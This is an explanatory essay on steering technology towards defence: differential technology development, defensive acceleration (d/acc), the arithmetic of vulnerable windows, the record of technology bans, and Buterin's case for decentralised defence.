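# Steering technology towards defence and the public good: frameworks, evidence and objections

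## What does it mean to steer technology towards defence and the public good?

Some technologists and funders hold that people can choose the direction of invention as well as its speed, and that tools which protect people should arrive before tools which endanger them. Their best-known proposals are differential technology development and defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the first in 2002, calling for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed the second in 2023, calling for speeding up technologies that favour defence without handing more power to a central authority.

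Suppose a foundation is choosing among three applicants. One team wants to make cheap equipment that clears airborne germs from schools and offices. Another wants to build a faster gene-synthesis machine, which makes DNA to order. The third maintains a free, open-source tool that searches computer code for security flaws. If the foundation backs whichever project promises the most benefit per dollar, it may well choose the machine, since faster DNA synthesis would help many kinds of medical research. To steer technology towards defence and the public good, it also has to ask how each tool could be misused and what protection will exist when it arrives. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom advises caution about speeding up DNA synthesis machines. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service than let anybody buy the equipment.

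### Why profit alone buys too little protection

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The maker of the DNA machine collects the sale price, but if a customer uses the machine to build a dangerous virus, strangers bear nearly all of the loss. Protection, in contrast, benefits people who don't pay for it. A school that cleans its air pays the whole bill, but pupils' grandparents and the other passengers on the pupils' bus also benefit. Because the school weighs the bill only against its own gain, it buys less clean air than everyone together would want.

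Bostrom considers the case of a harmful technology in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the forum summary *Differential technological development* reproduces. Suppose a technology would bring a small benefit B to its inventors and their country, but a larger harm H to the world as a whole. Inventors who care about everyone should refuse to build it. But if they expect a rival to build it anyway, they expect H whatever they do, and refusing would only give up B. Even fairly altruistic inventors would then go ahead. This argument depends heavily on the rival being just as quick. If refusing would delay the technology by several years, the delay may be worth giving up B.

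A public good is something that is hard to stop people from using and that one person's use does not use up. A free security tool closely fits this definition, since anyone can download it without leaving less for others. Such tools are hard to charge for, so most people who rely on them wait for someone else to pay. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), an announcement of security products, cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source software, whose code anyone may read and copy. In 94 per cent of the projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year. This does not measure the funding shortfall, because it counts people rather than money and a small team can be a good one. Still, a flaw in one popular networking library can affect thousands of systems, whose owners mostly contribute nothing to the library's upkeep.

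Markets do supply some protection. Door locks and bicycle helmets sell well because the buyer gets most of the benefit. But markets undersupply protection whose benefits spread beyond the buyer.

Much of what a funder might buy is also dual use, meaning that people can use it for protective or beneficial ends and for harmful ones. The DNA machine is plainly dual use, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges the same problem for AI models that help biologists study disease. The security tool is less obviously dual use, but attackers can exploit the same flaws that it finds for defenders to repair. When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders, in June 2026, it listed among the model's merits a score of 39.5 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 25.95 per cent for its general model. Defenders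 want that skill because a working attack proves that a flaw is real, but attackers want it too.

Knowing that a tool helps defenders is not enough, because it may help attackers more. The offence–defence balance compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it, for given parties and aims. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. An attack there would take almost no resources, and no affordable defence could save cities. In the actual world, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Physics happens to make these very hard to produce, and by Bostrom's count only nine states had nuclear weapons in 2019. Laser isotope separation could enrich uranium in smaller plants with less energy. Bostrom therefore wants researchers to avoid it, since slightly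 cheaper nuclear power would not make up for cheaper bombs.

### Why the order matters, and why choosing early is hard

Scientists often respond to such proposals by saying that somebody will build the dangerous thing anyway. Bostrom largely accepts this. His technology completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Anders Sandberg gives historical examples in support in *Differential Technology Development*. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters came a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

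Somebody eventually built each of these ideas, so they cannot show how many important ideas nobody will ever build. Sandberg's own survey of bans includes a case that fits the conjecture poorly. Governments agreed in 1977 not to use weather modification as a weapon, and no military has a useful version of it today. A defender of the conjecture can fairly reply that fifty years is a short time, but then no observation available now could refute it.

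Steering does not need the conjecture to be false. If every important technology is coming, its date is still open, and so is the state of the world that receives it. Bostrom would like protective technologies to come before the destructive ones they protect against. Where that is impossible, the aim is to shorten the gap, so that other countermeasures, or luck, can carry people through it. Sandberg points out that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, Sandberg argues, the peoples of the Americas would have escaped the epidemics that followed European ships. (This assumes that someone would have offered them the vaccines.)

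Bostrom also noted in the 2014 passage that researchers say funding makes no difference when a government proposes to cut their budget, but almost never say so when it proposes an increase.

Changing the order in which technologies arrive is different from speeding them all up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the forum summary, argues that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century far more pleasant, but the same things would then have happened a hundred years sooner. Dangerous inventions would presumably have arrived in the same order. Christiano assumes that progress eventually levels off, and not everyone accepts that growth has so little long-run value. Some think faster growth might lower the risk of catastrophe.

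To change the order, someone has to know early on which technologies are dangerous. This is difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. A technology is easiest to change before its effects are known, but by the time they are known, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials saw no significant military or economic value in the work, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Spotting such work was the censors' job and they still missed it, so a foundation reading grant applications will miss some dangerous technologies too.

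Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial), some are grey (harmful or mixed), and there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom acknowledges that steering makes no sense if the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. The analogy therefore needs some clue to the colour, such as a texture that people can feel before they draw and that correlates somewhat with colour. How reliable such clues are is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot between fields. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes improving them with a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie, though the same map could also guide someone who was looking for them.

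### From siege engineers to AI companies

The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg suggests that the earliest example may be the Mohists, the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, more than two thousand years ago. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed and taught defensive warfare techniques and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

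Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002. His definition, reprinted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), was to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up that of beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a technology to promote, because he thought it would help against other dangers such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as an example of the principle, and wonders how far such lists simply reflect the worries of the day.

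In 2019 Bostrom restated the principle. The new version names existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and covers dangers from nature as well as from technology. It also replaces "implementation" with "development", though this change may not matter much, since the 2002 paper discussed both. Bostrom extended the principle to lesser disasters too, if they kill at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cut world output by more than half for over a decade.

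Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors gave the idea a more technical form in 2022, without the word "beneficial". According to Sandberg, their principle is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". A funder who follows this version looks at a whole portfolio of technologies and asks which would make others less dangerous by modifying them, shielding people from them or replacing them.

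Buterin's essay on d/acc came the next year, partly as an answer to effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology should advance as fast as possible without deliberate steering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took up the phrase in January 2026, when he announced a strategy of "defensive acceleration" in a post on X (CISO Marketplace, *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security*, 2026). OpenAI expected its next coding models to be able to remove barriers to cyberattacks. Altman planned to begin by restricting criminal use and to shift over time towards speeding up defence (The Decoder, *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*). OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes an invitation-only programme that gives security researchers more capable or less restricted models.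 For similar reasons, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in April to give defenders more time to harden their systems (Goldman, *Anthropic’s Mythos reveals a growing security gap*, 2026).

The meaning of steering technology has shifted. Bostrom wanted to slow some technologies and speed up others. Altman argues for deploying current models quickly, so that defenders can fix software before stronger models arrive. By September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was calling the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In the same statement, quoted in Willison (2026), he warned against letting that need become an excuse for recklessness. The argument for training quickly may be right, but it applies the speeding-up half of Bostrom's principle to a dual-use technology, and it comes from a company that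 sells that technology.

### Defence, democracy and general benefit

People who talk about steering technology usually have more than one goal in mind, and they often don't distinguish between them. Defence means less harm from attacks, accidents and disease. Democracy here means that power stays widely spread and people can take part in decisions that affect them. General benefit covers everything that improves life whether or not there is a threat, such as cheaper medicines. Clean air in schools serves both defence and general benefit without threatening anyone's freedom, but many other inventions serve one goal at the expense of another.

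Surveillance is the hardest case. Bostrom included it in his 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies. His 2019 paper describes an extreme form in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in. Bostrom calculates that covering the whole world would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income. He suggests that such a system might be necessary if mass destruction ever became easy, but mostly leaves the objections to others. Nielsen expects surveillance by default to increase risk, and many people see it as a tool of tyranny. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about whether an oppressive government is one of the things people need defending against. By Sandberg's account, even the Mohists wanted a peaceful, authoritarian social order.

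The faster DNA machine could bring large general benefits and still weaken defence. A website where residents debate their city's budget may strengthen democracy but do nothing about a virus. Nielsen worries that supporters of the whole approach assume the cure for technology is more technology, which moves power towards the people who build it. Buterin's condition about central authority addresses part of that worry. Bostrom's definitions contain no such condition, so two funders who both say they favour defence can disagree about the same application.

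The conflict also appears within single programmes. In its *Daybreak* announcement, OpenAI writes that the most advanced defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few, but it also reserves its most capable and least restricted security model for defenders it has verified. Wider access would give the model to more attackers as well as more defenders.

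## How could changing the order of inventions reduce risk?

Differential technology development relies on how technologies affect one another. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, took low-emission energy as their model. Solar panels let people burn less coal, even though they don't make coal plants cleaner. They think governments could use similar interactions to reduce other risks, such as those from synthetic biology and AI. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), describes the same mechanism under a new name.

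### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues call a technology risk-increasing if it does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies protect people from it without changing it, and substitute technologies do much the same job with less risk.

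Permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, are a safety technology. They leave a warhead as destructive as before, but a thief or a rogue officer cannot set it off without the code. Sandberg says that the armed forces resented the locks and took many years to use them properly, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Safety technologies often achieve little if they come late, because by then engineers and organisations are used to working without them.

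Quantum-safe encryption is a defensive technology. Fully developed quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are developing methods meant to withstand them. These methods would reduce what quantum computers can decrypt without making the computers less powerful. Sandberg counts this as a clear example of differential technology development already under way. The new encryption is needed before quantum computers arrive, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists. A secret that has to last twenty years may need the new encryption up to twenty years before then.

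Refrigerators show that substitution can remove one danger but introduce another. Early ones used ammonia, which is poisonous if it leaks. Manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and Nielsen counts the switch as a case of the market working well, since the people who bought refrigerators also bore the danger. But CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which no buyer would notice at home, and the world then needed substitutes for CFCs too. Once those existed, people could stop using CFCs without giving up refrigerators.

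The boundaries between safety, defensive and substitute technologies are not sharp. Sandberg classes seat belts, airbags and crumple zones as defensive because the basic car stays the same, but a crumple zone is part of the car's body and could just as well count as a safety technology. For a funder, who has to cooperate probably matters more than the category. A safety technology is useless unless the makers or owners of the risky product adopt it, whereas people at risk can often adopt a defensive technology themselves. A substitute works only if the risky product's customers switch to it.

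Protection can also move harm onto someone else. The forum post *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of large cars, which shift risk onto people in smaller ones, and of flood barriers that increase erosion on neighbouring land. (People also disagree about whether some technologies are defensive at all.)

### How an earlier technology affects a later one

The order of inventions matters most simply when one technology depends on another. A telescope needs clear glass, and Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor powerful enough for its weight. If a dangerous technology depends on something that few people can make, whoever controls the supply can delay that technology. Nielsen's example is ASML, which has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China,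 and Nielsen guessed in 2024 that a rival might need well over a decade to match the company. But protective technologies often need the same component as dangerous ones, and restricting it then delays both.

An earlier technology can also change what another one does. Radio made telephones portable, and computers made almost any electrical machine programmable. Safety technologies work this way, but some new hazards also arise this way. Sandberg expects that AI and laboratory automation may make dangerous biology accessible to many more people.

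A technology can fall out of use without a ban if a substitute replaces it. Petroleum products replaced whale oil, and transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

Sandberg lists several advantages of arriving first. An early technology attracts investment and users, and later products may have to follow its standard. The public forms its attitudes around it, and legislators write rules with it in mind. A safer design that arrives a few years later may lose even if it is just as good. Still, being first is not always an advantage. According to Nielsen, three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in the aircraft's first year, and the Comet never really recovered. Other manufacturers quickly learned from the crashes to build much safer jets. They did so because the crashes were spectacular and harmed the customers themselves. A technology whose harm takes decades to appear,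 or falls on people who never bought it, can become established before anybody has much reason to object.

### The vulnerable window

The gap between the arrival of a hazard and the arrival of a defence against it is a vulnerable window. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and a complete defence in year 15, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of getting safely through one year is 0.98, and the chance of getting through all five is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.904. The chance of catastrophe is what remains:

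1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If funders bring the defence forward by three years, only two dangerous years are left, and the risk falls to 1 − 0.98^2, or about 4 per cent. Delaying the hazard by three years would have the same effect, because the risk depends only on the length of the gap between the two. The table gives other combinations.

| What changes | Hazard arrives | Defence arrives | Yearly risk in the gap | Total risk |
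|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Defence comes 3 years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2% | 4.0% |
| Defence comes 3 years sooner, hazard 1 year | Year 9 | Year 12 | 2% | 5.9% |
| Both come 3 years sooner | Year 7 | Year 12 | 2% | 9.6% |
| Defence comes 3 years sooner, hazard 4 years | Year 6 | Year 12 | 2% | 11.4% |
| A leaky ban halves the yearly risk | Year 10 | Year 15 | 1% | 4.9% |

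The middle rows cover dual-use research, such as a study of how a virus enters human cells, which can speed up both the hazard and the defence. If the hazard comes one year sooner and the defence three, most of the gain remains. If both come three years sooner, the gain disappears and the dangerous period just starts earlier. A funder who asks only whether a project will speed up the defence can therefore make things worse.

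Few defences are complete. Suppose instead that the defence only halves the yearly risk, to 1 per cent. With no defence, the total risk over the twenty years after the hazard arrives is about 33 per cent. The half-effective defence lowers it to about 22 per cent if it arrives in year 15, and to about 20 per cent if it arrives in year 12. Improving the defence would reduce the risk more than speeding it up. A defence that arrived in year 15 but cut the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent would lower the total to about 16 per cent. Much of the danger remains after an incomplete defence arrives, so getting it three years earlier reduces the risk by less than it would with a complete one.

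"Arrival" here has to mean when a technology comes into use rather than when it is invented, as the history of the nuclear locks suggests. It is rarely too late to start. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. In the example, bringing the defence forward to year 12 is worthwhile even if nobody thinks of it until year 11.

The real yearly risk will change over time, and may well rise as a technology spreads. The harm may also become harder to repair. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a technology whose dangers are uncertain, can allow for this by making remedies slower to arrive at larger scales. Going slowly at the start then gives people time to learn how dangerous the technology is and to find a remedy while that is still relatively easy.

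But delaying a technology can also increase risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between step risks and state risks. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and preparation can reduce it. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people are exposed to it, so delaying a technology that would protect them adds to the risk. McAleese estimates that delaying superintelligent AI by a year would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, which is little more than a guess, and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001 percentage points. Dangers from other technologies, such as engineered viruses, may be much larger than natural ones, and McAleese favours delay only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined.

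A rule that lowers the yearly risk can backfire if it also makes the dangerous period longer. Ten years at 1 per cent a year carry a total risk of 9.6 per cent, while four years at 2 per cent a year carry 7.8 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes this effect in a model of AI development. When the productivity of safety research was set to a quarter of its fitted value, a ceiling on risk raised the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points compared with going at full speed, because development had to slow down so much that risk accumulated over more months. Other assumptions about safety technology can reverse the result, so it is a reason to check how long a slowdown would last rather than a general argument against slowing down.

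### How well have bans worked?

Delaying a hazard usually means restricting it, and governments have often tried. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of advanced encryption because of concerns about crime and national security. The controls largely failed, because encryption consists of algorithms and code that people can easily copy across borders. With nuclear weapons, governments couldn't keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict the materials, processes and key components, because building a bomb is a hard engineering problem. Even so, Sandberg thinks the nuclear restrictions have depended more on political pressure than on law.

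A 1995 United Nations protocol banned laser weapons intended to blind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed it as the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had banned a weapon of military interest before it was used on the battlefield. Interest in blinding lasers seems to have stayed low, though weapons makers have developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors, which may partly get around the ban. Most countries also banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Sandberg attributes the success of those cloning bans to very low demand.

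From these and other cases Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or when its use is obvious. It also helps if few people want the technology and if decisions and enforcement happen at a single point. For example, a 2006 American law kept the country's online gambling market from growing by stopping banks and credit card companies from processing the payments, without outlawing the gambling itself. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans in the survey was completely effective.

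The conditions are plausible, but Sandberg drew them from examples rather than a systematic sample, and it is hard to know how much some of the bans achieved. Weather modification was already unreliable when governments banned its military use, and hardly anyone wanted to clone people. Both technologies might have stalled even without a ban. Nuclear weapons are stronger evidence because they clearly work and governments have strong reasons to want them.

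Bans can also slow down researchers more than criminals, because researchers mostly obey the law and need grants and good reputations. Decades of drug prohibition have drastically reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, but production and use remain widespread, and criminals have invented new drugs and new ways of making and smuggling them. If a ban on a dangerous biological technique worked the same way, it would mainly delay the people developing protection and so lengthen the period of vulnerability.

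Bostrom was pessimistic about bans in his 2002 paper. He wrote that imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but that a single breach could be fatal with destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild. Nielsen finds this too dismissive, arguing that house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also suggests that public opposition has stopped or delayed some types of nuclear technology, without any law against them, by making them too expensive to develop.

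The arithmetic supports Nielsen. In the example above, a ban that only halves the yearly risk cuts the total risk from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent, nearly as good as getting the defence three years sooner. This holds even if one breach would be fatal, because the ban makes that breach less likely. But Bostrom is right that such a ban cannot be the only protection, because the remaining risk of 1 per cent a year keeps adding up until a defence arrives.

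Speeding up protection has a large advantage over slowing down danger because it needs much less agreement. If each of twenty laboratories independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous organism is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is about 64 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps protective work. If each of twenty funders independently has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing the value of a neglected vaccine, the chance that at least one will pay for it is also about 64 per cent.

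Spending can make a technology arrive sooner. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, although both were part of national security races and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a tenth of its original level. Early purchases therefore make solar power cheaper for later buyers.

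### Could inventions have come in a different order?

None of this would help if inventions had to arrive in a fixed order. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that the broad order is fixed. Kelly cites as evidence that ancient societies on different continents developed technologies in much the same sequence, despite having little or no contact, and that different people have often made the same invention independently. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Kelly accepts that proof would require running history again.

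Famous cases of simultaneous invention are poor evidence of how common it is, because nobody lists the inventions that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count more fairly. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent had already been beaten to the result of their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. A later study of structural biology found that 2.9 per cent of proteins involved independent discovery by more than one team. For American patents, the rate was only about 0.02 per cent of applications.

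Clancy then calculates roughly that if somebody drops an idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. This assumes that the chance stays the same every year and that all ideas are alike, and Clancy doubts both. Periods when scientists were cut off from each other are some further evidence that an idea missed by one group may take others a long time to find. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides drifted towards different topics. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

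Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common when people can tell in advance that an idea will be big. An inventor who gives up work on an obviously powerful weapon should therefore expect a rival to build it fairly soon. But there may be nobody else working on a modest air filter or diagnostic test, so funding the filter is more likely to bring it forward than abandoning the weapon is to delay it.

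Even important inventions can arrive long after they become possible. According to a passage by Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily, the scientific and technological ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. An essay by Clancy, summarised in Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, concludes that a different history would probably have led to similar kinds of technology, but with different details, dates and sequences. If so, differential technology development would be possible, because it only requires that the timing and order of inventions can change.

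Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before they discovered radioactivity. By the time nuclear weapons arrived, some people might have been living on other planets, so a nuclear war would have been less likely to end humanity. This is speculative, since the settlements would have had to survive without supplies from Earth. The rockets would also have been ready to carry warheads.

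Sandberg's example of vaccines before long sea voyages is closer to what happened. Chinese records document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, about half a century after Columbus reached the Americas, but the practice may have begun several centuries earlier. If so, a protective technique existed before the voyages, but it had not spread to the people who needed it, and the epidemics happened anyway.

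## What does defensive acceleration propose?

As the case of inoculation suggests, a protective technology has to reach the people who need it. Vitalik Buterin's programme, defensive acceleration (d/acc), is about who holds such a technology as well as when it arrives. He wants people to be able to protect themselves without relying on a government or company that could refuse to help them or turn against them.

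Buterin set out defensive acceleration in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets. He contrasts three views of technological progress. Opponents of technology see safety in the past and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger in the past and utopia ahead. Buterin also sees danger in the past, but he sees several possible futures, only some of them good.

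He agrees with the accelerationists about most technology. Life expectancy has risen over the past century by far more than it dipped during the two world wars. But he disagrees with them about whether technology will develop in a good direction without deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He argues that solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund them.

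AI worries him for two reasons. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as human extinction at 8 or 9 per cent. He also fears what people might do to prevent such an outcome, since many plans for safe AI give a small group extreme power and trust it to behave well. Past dictators could not watch everybody, and they needed soldiers who might refuse an order. AI surveillance and robot armies could remove both limits.

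In all nine social media polls Buterin ran on this choice, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. However, Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), points out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run money. Such people would probably dislike central control.

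The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Defence comes first in Buterin's explanation. Decentralisation means that protection does not depend on one powerful organisation, and democracy means that people have a say in decisions that affect them. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, which Buterin credits as a source.

### Four fields of defence

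Buterin divides physical defence by scale, into protecting large things such as power supplies and defending against small things such as viruses. He divides digital defence by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defence when nearly everyone agrees, as when someone breaks into a bank account, and information defence when people may disagree, as when someone spreads a disputed claim about an election.

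Buterin thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure more than missile shields as a form of large-scale physical defence. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation, so he wants homes and villages to be able to produce their own power and food. His model is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. Starlink needs few cables or masts on the ground, but it is a weaker example of decentralisation than of defence because one company runs it. Buterin is wary of weapons, even those built for a defender. He told 80,000 Hours that somebody may start making them because of the war in Ukraine, and a year later a completely different war is happening in Gaza.

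Buterin's biological examples include air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light and vaccines that local laboratories could make from open-source instructions. In the interview he imagined a plague that kills 45 per cent of the people it infects, each of whom infects 18 others. Cleaner indoor air might cut the 18 to nine or fewer, but an outbreak shrinks only when each case causes less than one new case. If the number is nine, other measures must still prevent more than about 89 per cent of infections, compared with about 94 per cent without the cleaner air. Filters would therefore slow such a disease but not stop it. He would add early warning from sewage tests and nasal vaccines, and hopes to protect people worldwide within a month of the first detection.

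Zero-knowledge proofs are a good example of cyber defence. They use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With a digital passport, someone could prove to a website that they are a citizen of a particular country and have not already registered, without showing who they are. The site could then keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

Buterin likes Community Notes as a tool for information defence. Users of the social network X write corrections to other people's posts, and the algorithm prioritises notes that people across the political spectrum approve of over the most popular ones. He concedes that calling some tools of this kind "defence" is a stretch, because there may be no attacker. For example, Pol.is, an online discussion tool, uses a similar algorithm to help communities find points of agreement.

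By January 2025, Buterin had decided that safety and decentralisation were not enough without some idea of what people would do with them. In the follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025), he added an axis from "survive" to "thrive" and argued that the same research often helps with both. The table gives one of his examples for each field.

| Field | Technology | Helps people survive | Helps people thrive |
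|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Solar panels and batteries | Makes communities less dependent on distant supplies | Supports clean economic growth |
| Biological | Small, cheap medical imaging | Helps treat clots and cancers | Helps connect brains to computers |
| Cyber | Zero-knowledge proofs | Protects privacy | Makes more data available to science |
| Information | Algorithms that find agreement between groups | Corrects false claims among hostile groups | Helps cooperative groups make decisions |

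The overlap is useful to a funder, because a household may buy a battery for cheaper electricity and get the resilience as well. Some of the other links are guesses, such as Buterin's suggestion that research on how viruses linger in the body after Covid might be key to solving ageing. The new axis also makes the programme less selective, since almost any useful invention helps people thrive. A funder who wants to favour defence still has to ask how much an invention helps people survive.

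### What goes wrong without each part

Buterin defends combining acceleration, decentralisation and defence by considering what would happen if each part were missing. If people sped up technology and spread it widely but ignored whether it favoured attack or defence, no single group would be likely to take over straight away. But if attacking were easy, there would be a constant risk of catastrophe, and somebody could at any time offer protection and then never give up power, which would end decentralisation.

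Next, suppose that people speed up defence without caring who controls it. Buterin cites Bostrom's scenario of a world in which everyone wears a surveillance tag. He objects that the danger often comes from the centre, and he draws his evidence from the pandemic. Research funded by several governments may have caused it, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne, and compulsory measures produced a lasting political backlash. The first claim is disputed, and Buterin presents it only as a possibility. The other two show that central bodies make serious mistakes, but a fair comparison would also count the mistakes of people acting without them. Central purchasing also got vaccines to many people quickly.

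Buterin thinks that people who want decentralised defence but try to slow technology down give up enormous benefits and reward cheating, because whoever secretly carries on gets ahead. He accepts that restraint has sometimes worked, as with the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't believe it can work forever.

This argument shows at most that each of the three alternatives has a serious flaw. It doesn't show that defence, decentralisation and speed can be combined. The point about cheating also applies to d/acc, since a country that ignores the programme and builds whatever gives it an advantage may get ahead. Buterin's best reply is that a good defence protects people whether or not their rivals cooperate, but that depends on the defence being strong enough. The alternatives are also less distinct than the argument implies. Buterin describes central control as a spectrum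 and has proposed some regulation of AI, including legal liability for harm.

### Does easy defence favour free government?

Buterin's deeper reason for pairing defence with decentralisation is that free government "thrives best when defense is easy". Where attack is easy, he expects war until the strongest party wins and rules everyone else, whereas a community that can easily defend itself can turn down a would-be protector.

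His main example in *My techno-optimism* is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major decisions and many people don't know who the president is. He credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. He also cites Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose peoples long lived outside state control, as the political scientist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. He contrasts these places with the open steppes of Eurasia. He draws too on the historian Sarah Paine's distinction between sea and land powers. As he summarised it in the 80,000 Hours interview, sea powers tend to trade and value freedom, while land powers live by conquering or being conquered.

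Several countries don't fit this pattern. Afghanistan and North Korea are mountainous but don't have free governments, while Denmark and the Netherlands are flat and do. Japan is a group of islands, but military rulers governed it for most of the time from the twelfth century to the nineteenth. Being hard to invade can also make a country freer to invade others. Britain's navy protected Parliament at home, but it also carried soldiers to colonies whose people had little say in their own government.

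The German historian Otto Hintze took a view close to Buterin's in 1906. He argued that exposed land powers such as Prussia needed large standing armies, which strengthened absolute monarchs, while England could do without one and kept its Parliament. But the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin found in 2003 that mountainous countries were more likely to have civil wars in the second half of the twentieth century. Such terrain helps rebels fighting an elected government as well as peaceful cantons resisting an empire.

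Scott argued that many of Zomia's people had moved to the hills to escape taxes, forced labour and conscription. If so, the hills protected a way of life that people had already chosen rather than making them free, though that protection is still valuable.

Buterin raises the most important difficulty himself when he writes that he wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, not like that of feudal lords and their castles. Castles were easy to defend, so a lord could defy the king and dominate the peasants outside. When cannon made castles easier to destroy, kings gained power over lords. This fits the idea that easy defence keeps power dispersed, but dispersed power did not make most people free. Buterin could answer that ordinary people must control the means of defence. That makes the claim more plausible but also closer to true by definition, since people who can resist their rulers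 are already partly free.

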